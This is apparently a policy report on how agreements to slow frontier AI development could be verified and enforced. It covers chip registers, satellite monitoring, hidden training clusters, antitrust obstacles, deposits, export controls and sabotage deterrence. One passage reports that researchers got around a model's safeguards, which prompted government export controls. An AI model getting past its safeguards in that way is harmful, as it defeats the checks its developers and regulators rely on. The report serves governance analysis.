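The three verification layers that rely on people would catch a violation 78% of the time. Baker and colleagues caution that several of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. The layers would also not be independent at a secret site, because none of the chip-based ones help if inspectors don't know where the chips are.

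Governments could use some of the main methods much sooner than others. The times below are rough guesses for the case where governments want the methods to work.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centers, including ones under construction | What the chips are doing, and small sites | Now |
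| Chip register | Who owns how many chips, and where | Chips sold before it began, or made outside it | Months for new sales, longer for old ones |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are in place | Undeclared sites | Months after an agreement |
| Monitors attached to chips | Whether a cluster is training a large model | Chips without a monitor | A year or more of building and testing |
| Features inside chips | Location, and a record of the work done | Older chips | Several years |

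Outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of some of the biggest data centers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. The Huawei site uses the company's own Ascend chips, so a register of American chip sales would not include it.

Inspectors could check a register of chips by sampling it rather than checking every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 8,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick chips at random and ask to see each one, about 290 checks give them a 90% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, so inspectors would also want to watch chip factories.

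Chips can also help prove where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a trusted computer sends a chip a message and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The check requires a secret key inside the chip that nobody can copy to another machine. It could show that a chip had left the country, but not what the chip was doing.

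Features that record a chip's work would take longest to introduce, because chipmakers would have to design them in and customers would have to replace the chips they own. Industry growth would help. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has these features, chips without them would fall to 40% of capacity after one year and 16% after two. However, a government planning to cheat would keep its old chips for that purpose.

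### Clusters too small to find

These methods work best against large projects, and Anthropic's compute figures suggest that a dangerous project need not be very large. At 40% of their top speed, 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year, enough for most of the Claude models released in 2026. They would need about 11 megawatts, an ordinary amount for an industrial site.

Finding 8,000 missing chips among all those sold would be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A register that omitted 0.4% of that shipment would miss enough computing power for the secret run. Monitoring only the leading laboratories would not help either, because Epoch AI judges that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's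 AI compute.

Better methods would make the search harder every year. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and the secret project has access to the improvements, it needs fewer chips each year to match the same model:

| Years from now | H100s needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations, in one year of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 1,340 |
| 2 | 220 |
| 3 | 37 |

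After about three and a half years, the number falls to 16, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside declared sites. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, reaching 16 takes about five years and eight months.

In a reply to backslashN, one commenter argues that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so the slowdown can't last as long. The problem is especially serious for Plan A because it would publish every new method, all of which a secret project could then use. Vladimir Nesov answers that this all depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If they first appear in models that take 10^27 operations or more, inspectors have more time.

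The table also overstates what a secret project could do, because matching a model takes more than one successful run. A developer first needs many experiments, along with data, experienced engineers, and enough chips to run the finished model. The engineers might also reveal the project. The figure of 8,000 chips is best read as the minimum a well-informed project would need. Even so, inspectors who can reliably find only clusters of 100,000 chips would miss projects well above that minimum.

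A secret project that copies today's best model is less dangerous if declared developers have since built better ones. But under a strict common limit, declared developers can't build better models, and a small secret cluster could eventually overtake them. A long pause therefore needs checks that become more intrusive each year.

### When checking reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain why rivals seldom manage to limit their weapons even though both would save money. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

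They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq's government had reason to fear inspectors, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on its leaders. The Soviet Union long resisted inspections on its territory, which it regarded as a cover for spying. Satellites made it easier to limit missile launchers, since each side could count the other's silos without sending inspectors.

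In a simple version of the argument, v is the chance that the checks reveal a breach. Suppose a party gains 6 from cheating unnoticed and loses 4 if the others catch it. It has no incentive to cheat if 4v is at least 6(1 − v), so v must be at least 0.6. The checks also expose the party's secrets, a loss of 4v. The whole agreement is worth 3 to the party, so it will accept a v of at most 0.75. An agreement is therefore possible with any v from 0.6 to 0.75. If the secrets are more valuable and the loss rises to 6v, the party will accept at most 0.5, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

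The secrets an inspector could learn are probably more valuable in AI than in arms control. Knowing where a missile silo is helps in a war, but it doesn't help anyone build better missiles. An inspector who reads a developer's training code may learn methods worth a year of progress, which, if efficiency improves sixfold a year, is equivalent to having six times as many chips. Checking that one party has slowed down could therefore speed up the other. Anthropic gave this reason for removing METR's evidence, even though METR is an American nonprofit that builds no frontier models. A Chinese inspector at an American developer would get much less access, and an American inspector in Beijing could expect the same.

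The conflict is milder for some rules than for others. Counting chips reveals almost nothing about a country's AI methods. It does reveal the size of the country's AI industry, but rivals can already partly estimate that. Checking a share ceiling or a common limit requires access to logs and unreleased models. This is another reason to expect an early agreement between states to limit chips, even though limiting chips is a crude way to slow capability.

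Drafters can try to design checks that show whether a developer has complied without revealing its confidential information. Both countries could inspect a sealed computer, then let it examine the developer's records and report only whether the developer had broken the rule. Each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machine, and few people have experience building anything like it for AI. An evaluator such as METR does the same job using people, who see the evidence and publish a conclusion. Human evaluation of this kind may be good enough for agreements between companies.

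The opposite solution is to have fewer secrets. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators, and partly because companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what is public. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Publishing algorithms, as in Plan A, would leave inspectors with little to steal, but it would also help secret projects and remove the leader's advantage in methods.

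## What happens to a party that breaks the rule

Discovering a breach achieves little unless the other parties can impose a penalty that hurts the offender. If company A breaks its agreement with company B, A loses its $2 billion deposit and B no longer has to keep to the limit of 60 tasks. But B's best model completes only 52 tasks in December and does not reach 60 until the following March. Lifting the limit doesn't help B before then, so losing the deposit is the only penalty that would hurt A.

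Other penalties range from bad publicity to attacks on data centers. The more forceful ones generally hurt the enforcer more, so threats to use them are harder to believe.

### Loss of reputation

Bad publicity is a quick penalty that takes little effort to impose. Journalists, customers and employees can act within hours of learning about a breach, without anyone's permission. Alaga and Schuett note that a pausing scheme relies on developers' goodwill unless it has a means of enforcement.

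The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test products before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

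In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

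A company that scored zero may have had good security and kept it secret. But the public can't punish a breach it doesn't know about, and the only consequence of a low score was some embarrassment.

One broken promise was about how a company divides its computing power, which a share ceiling would limit. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team doing this research, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much, citing people familiar with the work.

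Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the model stayed on sale. Bad publicity may make a company publish a late report, but it is unlikely to make one give up a six-month lead.

### The White House accord

The most prominent promise of 2026 relies on reputation too. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

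1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

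None of the accord's four commitments limits pace, so a company could honor them all while training models as fast as its chips allow. It might not have to change much, since Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. The accord is shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties.

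The AI "constitution" is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord could still help a later pacing rule, because outside auditors and board committees could check a waiting period as easily as they check safety controls. A company that ignored the waiting period might also worry about angering a president whose officials had already forced one signatory to withdraw its best models.

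### Contracts and deposits

The threat of losing a deposit is more believable, because the company has already handed over the money and can't refuse to pay. An arbitrator could order the deposit forfeited within weeks of finding a violation, at little cost to anyone except the offender.

The difficulty is the size of the deposit. Suppose cheating is worth G to a company, the chance of discovery is q, and the company keeps what it gained even if the others catch it. A deposit D deters cheating only if

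q × D ≥ G.

If a breach has a 60% chance of being discovered, A's $2 billion deposit deters breaches worth up to $1.2 billion. Deterring a breach that gains a six-month lead worth $10 billion would take a deposit of about $16.7 billion. If A could earn 10% a year on that money elsewhere, setting it aside would cost about $1.7 billion a year. No start-up could afford this, so drafters would probably have to make deposits proportional to revenue.

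The parties must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to B, B has a reason to accuse A falsely. Giving it to an independent fund for safety research removes that incentive.

A court might still refuse to enforce the contract. American courts often reject agreed penalties that are far larger than the harm, and they generally won't enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law.

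### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A promise to improve products more slowly resembles a limit on output.

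Violating US antitrust law can bring criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them, they lose $120 million a year, and the companies could owe them $360 million for each year of the slowdown. Keeping a pacing rule could therefore cost a company more money than breaking it.

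Authorities have taken legal action before against competitors for jointly slowing a technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit the development of emissions-cleaning technology. AI companies would answer that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', delays a dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public.

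American courts may not accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. A society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

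Official encouragement doesn't provide much protection either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from government employees could not make a scheme legal. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the president's approval would not by itself allow them to use those meetings to limit how fast they develop AI.

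The subscribers' lawsuit, filed on 18 September, challenges an alleged private agreement between AI companies to slow down. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They trace the alleged agreement to the July statement by AI employees. So far their case looks fairly weak, because executives who publicly endorse an essay have not necessarily agreed on anything. A signed rule with a number in it would give plaintiffs much better evidence.

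The table ranks the main ways of slowing down by antitrust risk, though a court could disagree with the ranking.

| Form | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The government orders every company to obey the same limit | Very low | The companies obey a law and make no agreement with each other |
| Each company slows down independently | Low | The Sherman Act's ban covers agreements |
| Companies jointly ask for a law | Low | The courts protect petitions to government |
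| Companies share safety methods or write testing standards | Fairly low | Courts weigh the benefits, and registered research ventures and standards bodies owe single, not triple, damages |
| One auditor tells every company when to pause | Uncertain | Rivals needn't talk to each other, but a court may decide that they agreed through the auditor |
| Rivals agree on a limit, a date or a speed | High | They directly restrict competition |

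Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop subscribers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because companies can use a voluntary agreement made under it as a defense in an antitrust suit, but the government must sponsor the agreement and find that it serves national defense.

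Government officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI could begin work without one. Three days after Amodei's essay, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

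The AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests, but it is unlikely to be enough for a shared limit on the pace of development, because the companies would still face private lawsuits.

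### Liability for false statements

A government can punish a company for lying about its pace without ordering it to slow down. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly works this way. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

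Several companies could independently put the same 75-day waiting period into their frameworks, without a contract between them, and California could then enforce each promise under SB 53. But a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state could therefore act against a company that secretly broke its waiting period, but not against one that openly dropped it.

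The fine is also small for a large company, since one with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could miss a capable model trained with fewer.

Liability would be heavier for false figures in financial reports, where Dean and Larsen eventually want companies to disclose their use of computing power. Even there, a company could misclassify capabilities work or use outside chips without making a plainly false statement, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they have done neither.

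For a company with public shareholders, the possible losses are much larger than $1 million. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A 1% fall from $2 trillion would be $20 billion. If the price fell because the company had misled investors about its pace, they could sue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate.

Such cases are common enough to make the threat believable, but they often take years. And if a secret training run produces a much better model, the share price may rise, in which case shareholders will have no loss to recover.

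### What the US government did in June 2026

A government can act much faster when it controls access to a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers late that day (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

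The government imposed the export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 then became available worldwide again, while Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organizations.

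This case shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market in a few hours without a new law, though it was not a punishment for breaking a pacing rule. If the model had been earning $20 million a day, 18 days off the market would have cost Anthropic $360 million, or 360 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW. An export control can therefore restrict part of a developer's research staff as well as its customers, which matters for a rule about internal use. But American staff could have kept using the models, and nothing stopped Anthropic from training the next one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

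Such orders have drawbacks for the enforcer too. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign customers. OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 that month, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Deterrence also depends on a company knowing that it won't be punished if it complies. If it thinks officials may withdraw its model whatever it does, the threat of withdrawal gives it no reason to obey a pacing rule. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreign users "chaotic". In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded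 in technical facts".

### How far federal law could go

The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing system. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law to impose one lawfully, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without either.

Officials met the leading companies in early August and settled the framework's terms, but kept them private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems fair after June, because a company that declined a review would know what the Commerce Department could do. But the review concerns the release of models, and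 rival companies can't tell from a secret standard whether they all face the same limit.

Proposals in Congress go further. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing program before release. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, which is still under 1% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's June proposal would tie penalties to global revenue, so they would grow with the company. The European Union's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or up to $1.5 billion for that $50 billion company.

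These measures mostly govern testing and release, so they could enforce a conditional pause only on releasing models. Amodei's legislative principles would go further by putting a waiting period into law, and the bill by Sanders and Casar would stop advanced development, with prison as a possible penalty for offenders. Either would also solve the antitrust problem, since companies would be following a statute rather than an agreement with each other. But Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, and a national law would not bind China.

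### Refusing chips

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can block further sales to an offender. The United States can do this to a foreign developer within days by withholding export licenses. The threat is believable, even though American chipmakers would lose sales, because the United States already runs such controls.

Cutting off an offender's supply of new chips takes effect slowly because the offender keeps the chips it has. If its computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, it falls 20% short of that path after three months and 60% short after a year. That is a serious penalty for breaking a ceiling on growth, but a weak one against a company that needs only two more months to finish a forbidden model.

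Chips could instead need a renewed license to keep working, as Petrie (2024) describes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*. The exporter could then penalize a breach by refusing to renew the license once the current one ran out. A buyer would be reluctant to depend on such chips, and China would have another reason to make its own.

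Denying chips to an offender is harder within one country. Export controls don't cover an American company that buys chips in the United States for its American staff to use there. Nvidia signed the White House accord but did not promise to stop supplying companies that ignored the accord. If suppliers and developers agreed to cut off an offender, they could face an antitrust suit for organizing a boycott.

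### Letting the others resume

The other parties can also stop complying without going to court. Under international law, a serious breach of a treaty generally entitles them to suspend it. They could resume the restricted development the day they learned of the breach, but doing so would bring back the danger they had agreed to avoid.

The threat is believable if a country would do better by carrying it out than by staying slow. In the earlier two-country example, where the rival's victory scores 20, a country whose rival is rushing scores 29 if it rushes too and 8 if it stays slow, so it would clearly carry out the threat. But a country that thought a second racer would make disaster almost certain might prefer to stay slow, and its rival could take advantage of that.

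Ending the whole agreement is also too severe for a small breach. If A exceeds the limit by two tasks because of a measurement error, nobody benefits from an unrestricted race. The parties could instead allow a matching response, in which B may exceed the limit by two tasks until A returns below it. World Trade Organization rules similarly require retaliation to be proportionate to the harm done. Matching works less well in AI than in trade, because A can't unlearn what it discovered while above the limit.

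This penalty is strongest between parties that are close together. A follower far below a common limit cannot retaliate by speeding up, because the limit is not slowing it down, as B's position shows. A waiting period or a share ceiling slows every party from the start, so even a follower could retaliate by speeding up immediately, which makes these rules easier to enforce.

### Sanctions

States can widen a dispute to trade and finance by freezing an offender's assets, imposing tariffs or cutting its banks off from their own. A government can announce such sanctions within days, but they may take months or years to affect the target.

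Economic sanctions have a discouraging record. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007) counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 cases. Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) had accepted only 5 of the 40 successes in an earlier edition. These counts may understate how useful the threat of sanctions is, since a threat that deters a breach never leads to sanctions.

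China could also hit back. In October 2025, it announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed for many high-tech products. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and within weeks both governments had suspended their measures. Each knows the other can do serious economic damage, so sanctions are most believable against a smaller country that hosts a secret project. Between the United States and China, a threat to withdraw one trade concession would be easier to believe than a threat to end most trade.

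### Threats against a rival's projects

The most forceful penalty is to stop the forbidden project directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of this already restrains the great powers. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, they say, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centers. Building data centers away from cities and agreeing on which actions would provoke an attack should make the arrangement more stable.

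This threat needs no treaty, and a covert attack prepared in advance could work quickly. Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that intelligence agencies may misjudge how close a rival is, particularly if the decisive advance is in algorithms. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question whether sabotage would work reliably and warn that the doctrine could increase the risk of conflict.

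The attacker's own risk decides whether the threat is believable. Take the same scores as before, 54 if both countries go slowly, 29 if both rush and 8 if only the rival rushes. Suppose an attack makes the rival stop with probability p, starts a war as bad as extinction with probability w, and otherwise changes nothing. A country that could respond by racing should attack only if

54p + 29(1 − p − w) ≥ 29,

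so p must be at least 1.16 times w. A country too far behind to race starts from 8 and not 29, so it should attack even if war is up to 5.75 times as likely as success. The threat is therefore most believable when it comes from a desperate follower.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A forbidden training run can look much like a legal one, so a state might bomb a data center that was only serving customers. Explicitly threatening sabotage is too dangerous a way to enforce ordinary limits, though governments may keep the option in mind if a rival seems close to overwhelming power.

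### Matching each rule to an enforcer

The best enforcer is usually the one that can detect the breach and take away what the offender gained from it. Matching enforcers to breaches is a matter of judgment, and several of the matches need laws that don't yet exist.

| Rule | Most workable enforcer | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on chips or their growth | Governments that control chip exports | No new chips | Existing chips keep working, and a domestic company is harder to cut off |
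| Ceiling on one training run | A national regulator | A ban on using or selling the model, plus a fine tied to revenue | The company keeps what it learned |
| Ceiling on the share of compute | Securities regulators and shareholders, using audited reports | Liability for false figures | A company can exceed the limit openly |
| Waiting period | A national regulator with embedded evaluators | A longer wait and a fine tied to revenue | Needs a new law and does not bind foreign rivals |
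| Common limit between companies | A national regulator | A ban on using the model until the safety condition holds | Needs tests that companies can't manipulate |
| Common limit between states | The other states | A matching increase in their own limits | Empty if they are far below the limit |
| Conditional pause between companies | A regulator acting on an auditor's findings | An order to stop training, then a fine for each day of delay | The company may hide the failed test |
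| Conditional pause between states | The other states | Resumed development, with limited trade measures | Retaliation brings the danger back |
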